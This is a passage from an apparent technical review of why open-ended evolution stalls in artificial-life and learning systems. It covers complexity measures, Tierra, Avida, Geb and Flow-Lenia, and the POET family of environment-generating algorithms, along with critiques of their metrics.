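|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 bits | 400 bits | 400 bits | 225 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 400 bits | very low | at most about 400 bits | at most about 225 bits |
| Logical depth | low | low | unknown | unknown |
| Physical complexity | 0 | 0 | 350 bits | 184 bits with hosts, 0 alone |
| Assembly index | almost certainly over 45 | 10 | probably high | probably lower |

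Critics deny that the assembly index is new. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024), in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, argue that it belongs to the LZ family of compression methods, which save space by replacing repeated sequences with references to earlier copies, as ZIP files do. They also claim to prove that the index is equivalent to Shannon entropy. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) concludes that the theory's published results are therefore not unique to it. The theory's proponents do not accept that the index is a compression scheme.

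The critics are right that the two methods are related, since both give lower scores to objects that reuse earlier pieces. But closely related measures can still give different numbers for the same short string or molecule. The dispute also matters less for open-endedness than for the search for alien life. Even if the index works as intended, finding many copies of a high-scoring object indicates only that something is selecting or manufacturing complicated objects. A photocopier copying a page of random digits would also meet that test. To show that a system is still inventing, a researcher would have to track how the scores change over time.

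### Distance in an image model's embedding space

A recent approach to measuring novelty uses a trained model to compare images. In 2024 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced ASAL, a method for searching artificial-life simulations with vision-language models such as CLIP. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content have embeddings that are close together. To look for open-endedness, ASAL compares each recorded image of a simulation with all earlier ones and takes the highest similarity. A simulation scores well if this number is low on average, which means that its new images tend to differ from all the earlier ones.

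This should handle static better than a compressor does. Two frames of static differ at nearly every pixel, but a model trained on captions would probably place them close together as pictures of noise. However, the model becomes the observer, and it is likely to detect changes that people mention in captions and miss others. A colour change might count as novelty, but a new way of reproducing would not if it left the picture the same. The four test objects have no natural appearance, and if someone drew them as black and white squares, the organism would look much like the coin tosses.

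The score also has a ceiling. Embeddings have a fixed number of dimensions, and ASAL compares only their directions, so only finitely many can all differ by some minimum amount. Even a simulation that kept producing new things forever would eventually be scored as repetitive. With hundreds of dimensions that limit is remote, and gaps in what the model learned to recognize will usually matter sooner. ASAL++, a successor from 2025, uses a second model to propose what the simulation should evolve towards next, so the search depends on the biases of both models.

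### Passive and driven trends

The maximum complexity of organisms can rise even if evolution doesn't favour complex ones, whichever measure is used. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea distinguishes driven trends, in which increases are more common than decreases across most lineages, from passive trends, in which the two are equally common but a lower limit blocks further decreases. Life may have such a limit, because an organism much simpler than a bacterium could hardly survive on its own. Stephen Jay Gould compared life's history to the walk of a drunkard who starts beside a wall and can stagger away from it but not through it.

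In a simple model, every lineage starts at the minimum complexity, level 0. At each step, a coin toss moves it up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there if the toss would take it down. Four tosses have 16 equally likely sequences. If 16 lineages each follow a different sequence, six end at level 0, four at level 1, four at level 2, one at level 3 and one at level 4. Level 0 is still the most common, but the maximum has risen from 0 to 4 and the average from 0 to about 1.2, even though the coin favours neither direction.

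With 1,000 lineages, the most complex is typically at about level 33 after 100 steps and about level 340 after 10,000. This growth roughly follows the square root of time, so a researcher fitting a curve to it would correctly find no ceiling. A larger population alone can also raise the maximum. With a million lineages, it would typically be about level 48 after 100 steps.

If the chance of moving up is 55% instead, the trend is driven. After 10,000 steps the average is about 1,000, nearly all lineages lie between 700 and 1,300, and the region near the minimum is empty. One way to tell a driven trend from a passive one is therefore to look at the simplest lineages as well as the most complex. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants well above the minimum, where a passive trend should produce increases and decreases about equally often.

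A measure based only on the most complex member, such as the complexity count in the MODES toolbox, can't distinguish a passive trend from a driven one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the whole distribution of complexity, and preferably the family tree. The distinction affects what to do about a stall, because a passive trend needs room and time to continue, while a driven one also needs something that keeps rewarding complexity.

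Selection can still act during a passive trend, favouring complexity in one lineage and simplicity in another, as it did when Tierra's parasite prospered with less code. Adami and colleagues' law assumes a fixed environment, so it is also compatible with a passive trend over the whole history of life, during which environments kept changing. The fossil evidence is unclear. After studying animal fossils in 1996, McShea concluded that something may be increasing, but questioned whether it was complexity.

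### Novelty without complexity, and complexity without novelty

Physical complexity is the best of these measures for judging whether evolution is storing more useful information, if researchers can collect a population or test mutants. For a grid of cells with no agreed genome, compression is easier to compute, but it needs a comparison with noise. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) search for simulated worlds that differ not only in how well they compress, but also in how evenly matter is spread at several scales and how strongly some variants increase their share of the matter. An embedding-based score is better for judging whether a person watching would see something new.

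None of these can replace a measure of novelty. Standish notes that most people equate open-ended evolution with growing complexity, although the two seem to be different. Complexity can rise while little else happens, as in Channon's population of ever-longer bit strings. Novelty can also continue at constant complexity. The original Tierra organism has room for 80 instructions but uses only about 70, so roughly 10¹⁵ different genomes would behave exactly as it does. A count of new genotypes could therefore keep rising for longer than anyone could run the program, even if no new behaviour appeared.

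Over infinite time, endless novelty forces Kolmogorov complexity upwards, as in the program that lists all strings. Some definitions of open-endedness therefore require unbounded complexity. But physical complexity need not rise, since infinitely many different genomes can all have zero physical complexity. The argument is also weak for finite runs. Avida's genomes of 100 instructions, drawn from a set of 28, allow about 10¹⁴⁵ combinations, far more than any computer could try, so if such a system stops producing anything new, it has not run out of genomes.

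## Stalling in digital evolution: Tierra, Avida and their successors

Tierra and Avida both slowed or stopped with nearly all of their possible genomes untried. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, built Tierra in the early 1990s because he thought the programmers of most evolutionary simulations limited the results in advance by choosing the genes, their variants and the rule for selecting among them. Ray argued in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that self-copying programs would be free of these limits, since each would have to cope with the others as they evolved.

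### Parasites in a block of memory

Tierra's world is a block of memory, usually about 60,000 instructions long, which Ray called the soup. He put a single 80-instruction program into it. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much free memory and copies itself there. The programs take turns on the processor. Once the soup is about 80% full, Tierra starts removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that have caused the most errors. Random bit flips mutate the programs.

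A Tierra program locates code by searching memory for short patterns of markers. The ancestor marks its end with 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100, so flipping one bit turns the second pattern into the first. When a program with this mutation searches for its end, it finds the start of its copying routine instead. It therefore calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those. This copy is the parasite, which reproduces by running a neighbour's copying code. It can do this if a neighbour is close enough, because Tierra lets programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it.

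An arms race followed over about a billion executed instructions, producing relationships that Ray had not programmed. Programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites then appeared. They captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were close relatives, and some evolved into 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others of their kind. Cheats as short as 27 instructions then invaded these groups by seizing control of the processor as it passed between neighbours.

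Most of these new programs were shorter than the ancestor. Ray gave every program the same amount of processor time per turn, so shorter programs reproduced faster. When he raised the mutation rate to speed this up, programs shrank to 22 instructions in one run and to 27 or 30 in others, and then stopped shrinking, however long he continued. The 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. The runs that stopped at 27 or 30 had evidently got stuck, since a program of 22 was possible.

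### Longer code without more complexity

Ray also tried giving programs processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the advantage of being short. Most programs stayed 80 to 90 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long took over. The dominant lengths kept changing within that range, but Ray never saw a community leave it.

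This growth added very little information. Standish measured Tierra's physical complexity in a run of this kind that lasted six billion instructions, and found no increase as programs lengthened. He cautioned that this was not an especially long run. He had noted in an earlier paper, *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, that Tierra produces most of its diversity at the very start.

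Selection for short programs strips down the code, but without it the code fills with junk. Standish, in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, looked for a setting in between. He gave programs processor time in proportion to their length raised to a power between 0.9 and 1, and planned runs of ten billion instructions. At a power of 1, a program eventually filled more than half the memory, which left it no room to reproduce and ended the run. Powers of 0.95 and 0.96 gave the highest complexity. In the best run, a program with nearly twice the ancestor's complexity appeared within the first 50 million instructions. One more program exceeded the ancestor's complexity after 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple ones appeared after that. Standish found no open-ended growth in what he called a small pilot study.

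Standish also suspected that the random numbers contributed to Tierra's stall. A computer normally generates them with a short program, so a run can't contain more information than its starting conditions and its code. He substituted numbers derived from physical noise in the hardware, but the gain in complexity was probably not statistically significant. This limit on information can hardly explain the stall, because the ancestor's complexity is only about 350 bits and the simulator's code alone contains far more information than that.

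### The hardest of nine logic tasks

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 and added rewards for computational tasks so that selection could favour something besides fast copying.

The best-known result comes from Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They rewarded programs for performing nine logic tasks, each on one or two strings of 32 bits. The instruction set contained only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs had to build every other operation from it. The hardest task, EQU, marks the positions where two strings agree and takes at least five NAND operations. Performing a task multiplied a program's processor time, by 2 for the easiest and by 32 for EQU.

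The researchers ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs for about 16,000 generations, rewarding easier tasks as well as EQU, and 23 of the populations evolved EQU. In another 50 populations they rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it, although these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No single easier task was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for each easier task and each pair of them in turn, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

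The researchers also traced every ancestor of one program that evolved EQU. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change in its line. The change just before it had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, but when they reversed that change, EQU disappeared. Evolution in Avida can therefore pass through a bad genotype on the way to a better one, at least if the bad genotype leaves descendants quickly enough.

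By the 306th change, this line could perform all nine tasks. Each task was rewarded only once, so the rewards could multiply processor time by at most 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The researchers fixed this limit when they wrote the list of tasks. A program that evolved a way to add two numbers would have received no extra processor time, because addition wasn't on the list. Copying efficiency, the other part of fitness, was also limited, because a program must execute at least one instruction for every instruction it copies. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to copy 50, so its efficiency could improve less than fourfold.

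The ceiling doesn't explain everything, however. Twenty-seven of the 50 populations hadn't evolved EQU by the end, so they either stopped or ran out of time well below the ceiling.

### Lengthening the list

In *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), Wiser, Dolson and colleagues evolved ten populations for 200,000 generations. They rewarded 77 tasks, each of which took up to three inputs, and rewarded each task up to ten times. In all ten populations, a curve with an upper limit fitted the growth of fitness better than a power law.

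The researchers then used the most common genotype from each population to start ten new populations, which they ran for another 200,000 generations. Seventeen of these 100 populations passed the ceiling projected from the first half of the experiment. One original population had barely improved for more than 100,000 generations, but soon after the restart one of its descendant populations became over a million times fitter in a few jumps. The projected ceilings also differed widely between populations that had started from the same ancestor in the same environment, so at most one ceiling could have been the true limit.

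A longer list of rewarded tasks raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Wiser and colleagues accept that a best genotype must exist if organisms don't affect one another's success, but argue that it may be too far off to matter in any experiment. Their results are weaker evidence of open-endedness because they measured fitness, not novelty. A program that puts a task it already performs inside a loop can be rewarded ten times and become about 1,000 times fitter without performing any new task.

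Interaction between organisms is another way to maintain selection pressure. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a version of Avida with parasites. Hosts take up resources by performing logic functions. A parasite can infect a host only if it performs a matching function, and it then takes some of the host's processor time. A host can escape by switching to a function the parasites lack, until they evolve it too. This favors hosts that evolve harder functions, but the experiment had only nine functions for hosts and parasites to evolve.

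### Geb

Channon's Geb contains competing creatures controlled by neural networks and has no list of tasks. As of 2019, Channon described it as the only system to have reached the unbounded class on the revised activity test.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) varied the size of the world, which limits the population, and the maximum number of neurons per creature. The complexity of the most complex creature levelled off when he raised only one of these limits. When he raised both, it kept rising as far as he tested, in runs that took years and included billions of reproductions.

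This is better evidence than the activity classification, because it concerns the creatures and not just how long their components last. It also shows how easily an experiment can miss the cause of a stall, since someone who had enlarged only the world would have concluded that Geb didn't need more room.

But complexity grew only logarithmically with whichever limit was lower, the one on population or the one on neurons. In the simplest case, if a limit of 1,000 allows a certain complexity, doubling that complexity takes a limit of a million, and doubling it again takes a trillion. The result also comes from comparing ever larger worlds, each of which still has a cap on neurons. And it doesn't address the older complaint that people watching Geb see little of interest, since a more complex neural network may still do nothing that looks new.

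### Four conditions, tested in Chromaria

In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed that an open-ended world must meet four conditions. Individuals must pass some non-trivial test before they can reproduce, and new individuals must create new ways of passing it. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world, and their size and complexity must have no limit in principle.

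Soros and Stanley built a simple world called Chromaria to test these conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes that can reproduce only after settling in a place whose colours resemble their own. A settled creature becomes part of the landscape, and its colours give later creatures new places to settle. Soros and Stanley compared this world with versions that lacked one of the conditions, and reported that evolution produced less in those versions. Without the second condition, settled creatures wouldn't become part of the landscape, and evolution could only match the colours that the programmers had painted there at the start.

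Removing a condition can show that Chromaria needs it, but not that other worlds need it or that the four conditions together are enough. Tierra seems to meet three of them, since its programs create openings for one another, control their own interactions and have room to grow. If it fails one, it is most likely the first, because its programs only have to copy themselves, and a program of 22 instructions can do that.

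### Missing ecology

When organisms are part of each other's environment, the best genotype can change whenever the population does. Ray found direct evidence that interactions at least preserve variety. With mutation turned off, he ran self-copying programs of twenty different lengths together for 30 million instructions, and only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the experiment with one parasite genotype added, sixteen lengths survived, counting the parasite.

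But this experiment tested whether existing variety survived, and when mutation was on, Tierra stalled despite its parasites. Ecological feedback may be necessary to prevent stalling, but the feedback in Tierra was not enough to do so.

Standish suggests that the complexity of Tierra's whole network of interactions may be a better measure than the complexity of its most complex program, since the fossil record shows growing diversity far more clearly than growing complexity in individual organisms. He had no good way to measure the network's complexity, so his runs don't show whether the network grew more complex while the programs stayed simple.

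### Too few kinds of novelty

Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues argued in 2016 that novelty comes in three kinds, depending on how much it changes an observer's model of the system. Variation changes the value of something already in the model, as a new genotype does. Innovation adds something to the model, such as a new relationship between organisms. Emergence requires a new kind of concept, as when single cells became parts of animals. In these terms, Tierra had an almost endless supply of variation and an early burst of innovation, but it never produced a lasting new level of organisation.

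Ray extended Tierra to run across a network of computers, hoping that the varied conditions of the Internet would set off something like the Cambrian explosion. By Standish's account, the team got multicellular programs to persist under mutation instead of reverting to single cells, but complexity still didn't grow.

Other researchers have built the possibility of larger units into the rules. Packard and colleagues describe two such systems. In Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry, a fixed formula assigns fitness to groups of neighbouring entities as well as to single ones, which greatly enlarges the range of possibilities evolution can explore. In DISHTINY, by Matthew Moreno and Ofria, cooperating groups form on several scales. These systems show that evolution will use larger units when the rules provide for them, but not how a system could develop units that nobody provided for, which is the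 harder part of the problem. Banzhaf's scheme is clearer about what Tierra lacks than about why Tierra lacks it.

### Too little time, too few organisms

The runs may have been too short. Programs in Ray's communities stayed at about 80 instructions for up to 1.44 billion executed instructions before suddenly changing, and Wiser's populations eventually exceeded their apparent limits. Standish notes that life on Earth remained at much the same level of complexity for its first two billion years.

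Tierra's runs were shorter than their instruction counts suggest. Standish's runs executed ten billion instructions in a memory of 131,072, which has room for only about 800 programs like the ancestor. Each program takes about 800 steps to copy itself, so each run lasted about 15,000 generations. Longer programs give about the same figure, because fewer fit in memory but each takes longer to copy. Wiser's first runs lasted more than ten times as many generations.

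The case for running these systems longer is therefore stronger than their reputation suggests, but it doesn't apply equally to all of them. A longer run of Avida can't add a tenth task to its list of nine. In Tierra, the most complex program appeared almost immediately, and billions of further instructions produced nothing as complex.

David Ackley proposed a requirement he calls indefinite scalability, which a system meets if more hardware always allows more complexity. Packard and colleagues explain that, in an open-ended system, the complexity a world can hold should grow in proportion to its size in space and time. Geb's logarithmic growth is much slower than proportional, but Channon's result covers only the most complex creature, and total complexity across the world might grow faster.

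*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's work as evidence that a shortage of computing power is at least partly holding artificial life back. It adds that single processors have almost stopped getting faster, so larger worlds will have to run on many processors at once.

### Flow-Lenia

Michel and colleagues tested the effects of space and time in their 2025 study of Flow-Lenia, a simulation in which matter flows across a grid and is never created or destroyed. Each piece of matter carries its own parameters, which control how it moves. When matter with different parameters meets in a cell, a mixing rule determines which parameters the cell adopts, so some parameters spread and others disappear.

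To choose a mixing rule, the researchers ran several for 500,000 steps on a grid of 512 by 512 cells. They measured evolutionary activity by squaring every increase in a version's share of the matter and adding up the results. With the best rule, activity rose quickly for about 10,000 steps and then more slowly, but didn't stop. This continued rise is weak evidence of open-endedness, because the total can never fall and keeps growing even if old versions merely alternate. For example, a version adds 0.04 each time its share climbs from 40% back to 60%.

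The researchers then searched for varied worlds in runs of 10,000 steps on a smaller grid, chose 40 of them, and reran each at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. The largest of these 1,680 runs had 36 times the original area, and the longest lasted 320,000 steps. Total activity and the compressed size of a video of the run grew with world size and run length, but activity per unit of matter per step and video size per cell per step generally fell. At 320,000 steps, the largest worlds contained about 180 different versions of the parameters on average, about four times the 47 or so in the smallest worlds, despite having 36 times the area.

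Some of the largest worlds did produce coherent structures bigger than an entire small world, but Michel and colleagues warn that these may be a passing stage. The small worlds seemed to settle down within 10,000 to 40,000 steps, while the largest may still have been changing after 320,000.

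## Stalling when environments and agents evolve together: POET

Flow-Lenia's physics, like Tierra's, stays the same for the whole run, so new challenges can come only from the other inhabitants. POET also evolves the surroundings, which are obstacle courses, and trains a separate neural network to walk each one. It stalls when it stops producing courses that are both new and passable.

### Courses, walkers and transfer

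The walker is a simulated two-dimensional body with two legs and a motor at each hip and knee. Ten rangefinders detect the ground ahead, and 14 other readings describe the body's position and motion. A network with two hidden layers of 40 units turns these 24 numbers into four motor commands. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

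In the main 2019 experiments, each course had five parameters: the heights of its lowest and highest stumps, the widths of its narrowest and widest gaps, and the roughness of its ground. POET starts with one flat course and an untrained walker. It then repeatedly creates courses, trains walkers and moves them between courses.

POET creates new courses by making up to 512 altered copies of the courses whose paired walker scores at least 200, for example with stumps 0.2 units higher or gaps 0.4 units wider. Each new course comes with a copy of its parent course's walker. POET discards the course unless that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, a test called the minimal criterion. Below 50 the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 there is little left to learn. POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those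 of the five most similar courses so far. It then goes down the ranking, tries the other walkers on each course, checks the criterion again with the best of them, and admits courses up to a set number. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest pairs.

POET trains each walker only on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tests 512 slightly altered versions of a network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.

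POET can transfer walkers between courses. It regularly tests every walker on every other active course, both as it is and after one step of training there, and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy gradually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training.

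About half of all transfer attempts replaced the resident walker. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off in three more runs, POET solved no "extremely challenging" courses. Courses in this category have a maximum stump height of at least 2.4 units, a maximum gap width of at least 6 units and a roughness of at least 4.5.

### Comparing courses by how they rank the walkers

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaces POET's fixed list of numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to these networks, so they can in theory produce any landscape at any resolution.

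Courses had no shared list of numbers to compare, so POET needed another way to measure how different two courses were. The new method, PATA-EC ("performance of all transferred agents environment characterization"), counts a course as different in kind if it changes which walkers do well. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but may do best among stumps.

To calculate the measure, POET tests every current and archived walker on each course. It clips the scores to a set range, since differences between failures, or between walkers that all complete the course easily, don't matter for learning. It then replaces the scores with ranks spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 and takes the straight-line distance between two courses' lists of ranks. In the following example, the second course reverses the order of five walkers.

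| Walker | Score on course 1 | Rank value | Score on course 2 | Rank value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 240 | 0.25 | 110 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 150 | −0.25 | 210 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| E | 90 | −0.5 | 250 | 0.5 | 1 |

The distance is √(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.58, the largest possible for five walkers. If the second course had only swapped A and B, the distance would be about 0.35. If it had lowered every score by 30 points, the distance would be zero, because a course that is harder for every walker by the same amount doesn't count as different.

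Ranks also ignore the size of score differences. Suppose five walkers do almost equally well on a course and small accidents decide their order. A random order is typically about 1.1 away from any given order, so the course would look very new. Clipping prevents this only when the scores fall outside the set range.

Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC on the old five-number courses, where they could compare it with the original measure. It produced courses that were just as varied and difficult but needed about 82% more computation, which they considered acceptable for a measure that doesn't depend on the domain. They also made transfer stricter by requiring an incoming agent to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after its own training step. The share of current agents replaced fell from 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same results with about 20% less computation.

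### Flat after 20,000 iterations

To compare the two versions over a long run, Wang and colleagues introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. To count, a new course must be neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and a walker must solve it later in the run.

They ran each version five times. A run of 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours. The two counts were similar at first. The original POET's count flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's rose almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000.

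Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to training time. A pair can't produce new courses until its walker scores well enough, and this takes longer on harder ground. They don't show data for this, but their 2019 results support it. In those runs, POET needed an average of about 640 iterations to solve a course in the lowest of three difficulty categories and about 2,180 in the highest. They also expect the count to stop growing eventually, because in such a simple world POET will run out of courses that the walker can physically cross. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded".

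They explain the original version's plateau by its encoding, which offers only a few types of regular obstacle. POET probably ran out of settings that gave the walkers a new problem they could solve, not settings altogether, since the stump and gap ranges alone allow more than 120,000 combinations. The walker's body and network were the same in both versions, so they can't by themselves explain why only the original plateaued. The new distance measure and the stricter transfer rule are also unlikely explanations, since neither had produced harder or more varied courses on the old encoding. The encoding is therefore the most likely cause.

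A family tree of the first 100 courses in an Enhanced POET run has several deep branches. In most digital evolution, one lineage takes over and the tree has a single long trunk. But POET admits the most novel courses and removes the oldest instead of the worst. These rules make a takeover less likely, so the branching reflects them as well as what POET discovered.

### Training directly on POET's courses

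A rising count would mean little if any trained walker could cross the late courses. In 2019 Wang and colleagues used evolution strategies to train new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved. On three courses with a single type of obstacle, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

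The 2020 test was broader, covering 15 courses. From each of the five runs, the researchers chose the hardest course solved early, the hardest from the middle and the hardest solved late. They trained walkers directly on these courses, using evolution strategies and proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that began with flat ground and raised the landscape to its full height in steps of 2%. Each attempt received as much simulated time as POET had spent on the course and its direct ancestors. Both approaches could solve early courses, but they did significantly worse than POET on middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late courses.

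This comparison favours POET in two ways. POET had already solved every course in the test, so it couldn't fail. The time allowance also appears to leave out the training of walkers on other branches, even though some of those walkers later moved onto the chosen course. But the finding has support from outside the original team. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes how POET-style systems in general eventually create environments that training from scratch can't solve.

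These controls are also the best evidence that POET does more than change at random. Because the courses started flat, random changes alone could have made them harder, as in a passive trend, but would not have produced walkers that could cross the harder courses.

### Networks that grow

Even with unlimited courses, a walker might fail because its network is too small. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* by letting the walkers' networks grow. They used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts by connecting inputs directly to outputs and then adds nodes and connections. In Enhanced POET, they compared these walkers with walkers whose networks had a fixed design, either the usual two layers of 40 units or two layers of 20.

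The 20-unit version solved far fewer courses. The 40-unit version kept up with the growing networks early on, but its ANNECS count rose more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. The count for the best version with growing networks kept rising steadily. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks stagnate because they lack capacity, and that a larger fixed network would only delay the stagnation.

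They ran each version only twice, because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours. A more serious problem with their conclusion is that, for most of the experiment, the version that did best used fewer nodes than any of the others. Network size was therefore probably not what held the 40-unit walkers back.

The growing networks had other advantages. NEAT keeps a whole population of networks on each course, and the most successful version tested far more candidates than the fixed designs did. The rule for transfer also mattered. A second version with growing networks, which replaced the entire population on a course after a successful transfer, added nodes much faster but slowed slightly. The most successful version replaced only one group of similar networks. Versions with random transfer or no transfer did so poorly that the researchers stopped them early.

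The clearest evidence about capacity comes from the two fixed designs, which used the same training method and differed only in size. By a simple count, the smaller network has about 1,000 connections and biases, and the larger has about 2,800. The smaller one did much worse, so a network can be too small. But this doesn't show that 40 units per layer became too few at 13,000 iterations. In the 2020 runs, walkers with the same 40-unit design slowed only after 30,000 iterations. Those runs had 40 active courses, while Nasir and colleagues used 20 to save computation, so the number of courses may also affect when a run slows. A run with a larger fixed network, such as 80 units per layer, would have tested that explanation directly.

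### Telling the two ceilings apart

POET can stall because its encoding has no new challenges left or because its walkers can't learn the challenges that remain. ANNECS stops rising in both cases, but the remedies are different. If the encoding has run out of challenges, it needs to be richer, since giving the walkers a larger network can't add new kinds of obstacles. But a richer encoding won't help walkers that already fail at most of the obstacles they meet.

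The courses that don't count toward ANNECS could show which limit a run has reached. If the encoding is the limit, more and more new courses should fail the minimal criterion because they are too easy. If the walkers are the limit, new courses should fail because they are too hard, or enter the population and remain unsolved. If the run is only slowing down, walkers would still solve the courses but take longer each time. Researchers could learn more from a run by publishing the number of courses in each group, and the time walkers took to solve them, alongside the ANNECS curve.

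The evidence that the encoding sets a ceiling is fairly strong, since the count kept rising in the version with richer courses and the same walkers, but the evidence that network size sets one is weak. The walker's body sets another limit, because no network can make two short legs jump an arbitrarily wide gap. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019 and suggested evolving the body as well.

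Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment*, used POET to evolve robots' bodies along with their controllers. The POET runs produced more varied bodies than evolution in a fixed environment or through a set sequence of environments. But the runs were too short to reach very difficult courses, so the experiment doesn't show whether evolving bodies would postpone a plateau.

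### What ANNECS counts

ANNECS excludes some trivial kinds of novelty. It doesn't count a course of random spikes that no walker can cross, or a flat course that every walker finds easy. Wang and colleagues also argue that the 2020 result validates the measure, because they expected a limited encoding to stall and the count went flat. This is a reasonable first check, but it makes the argument partly circular. The check depends on already knowing that the encoding was limited, so the flat curve can't also be independent evidence that the encoding caused the plateau.

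The count depends on the thresholds. Suppose the best existing walker reaches the end of a new course with 260 points. Under the 2019 limits, the course isn't too easy, because 260 is below the upper limit of 300, but the walker has already solved it, because 260 is above the solving threshold of 230. The course would add one to the count although no walker had learned anything. Lowering the upper limit to 230 would exclude such cases and might change the shape of the curve.

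The count also depends on the system's own agents, and a system can score lower because its walkers learn general skills. Suppose the walkers in one system must learn each of 100 courses separately, so the system scores 100. In a second system, the walkers discover a gait on the tenth course that earns more than 300 points on all the others. The remaining 90 courses are then too easy to count, so this system scores only 10. ANNECS is therefore safer for tracking one system over time than for comparing systems with different agents, which is how Nasir and colleagues used it.

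Finally, ANNECS counts all courses equally. The first course that requires a walker to jump adds one, and so does a later course with a slightly wider gap. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) objects that an agent could keep raising the count by struggling with and then solving one new maze after another, without becoming more capable in general. It concludes that a better measure would have to consider how the agent behaves and how much the tasks differ, and work in any domain. PATA-EC measures one kind of difference between tasks, but ANNECS doesn't use it to weight the courses it counts.

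### Later experiments

In *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), Dharna, Togelius and Soros adapted POET to video-game levels and warned that its dynamics were "still largely unknown" because researchers had run so few experiments. The cost of the runs partly explains why there were so few.

Some of that computation is due to POET's method of search. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) trained a single walker on similar terrain with a method called ACCEL, which keeps the courses where the walker seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score and makes small edits to them. ACCEL created and solved courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% as many simulated steps. The number of iterations before a plateau is therefore a poor guide to how many challenges a terrain can provide,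 since another method may work through them much faster.

The two methods set their walkers different tasks, however. POET fixes the exact layout of each course, so its walkers specialize in particular courses. ACCEL's walker faced a new random layout each time and solved only 12% of unfamiliar courses in the hardest category. It also struggled on six settings taken from POET's runs, although nine of ten training runs produced a walker that solved at least one of them at least once in 100 tries.

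ACCEL also describes its courses with a short, fixed list of numbers, so it has the same encoding ceiling. *Autoverse* (2024) presents a game language in which the rules can change along with the layout. It argues that no system of this kind has yet shown truly open-ended learning, partly because the environments are too poor. It also suggests that agents may never start learning in some generated environments, because rewards are rare and reaching them takes an unusual sequence of actions. The researchers therefore first trained agents to imitate solutions found by a search program. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) lists, among POET's later successors, a system in which a language model generates both the environments and their rewards.

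## Stalling in self-play and automatic curricula

POET needs a program that keeps inventing courses, but when agents compete, each one's learning changes the task the others face, so nobody has to design the next problem. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. Suppose a predator has learned to wait at a waterhole by day, and its prey then start drinking at night. The predator tries new behaviour only because the old behaviour no longer works, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation".

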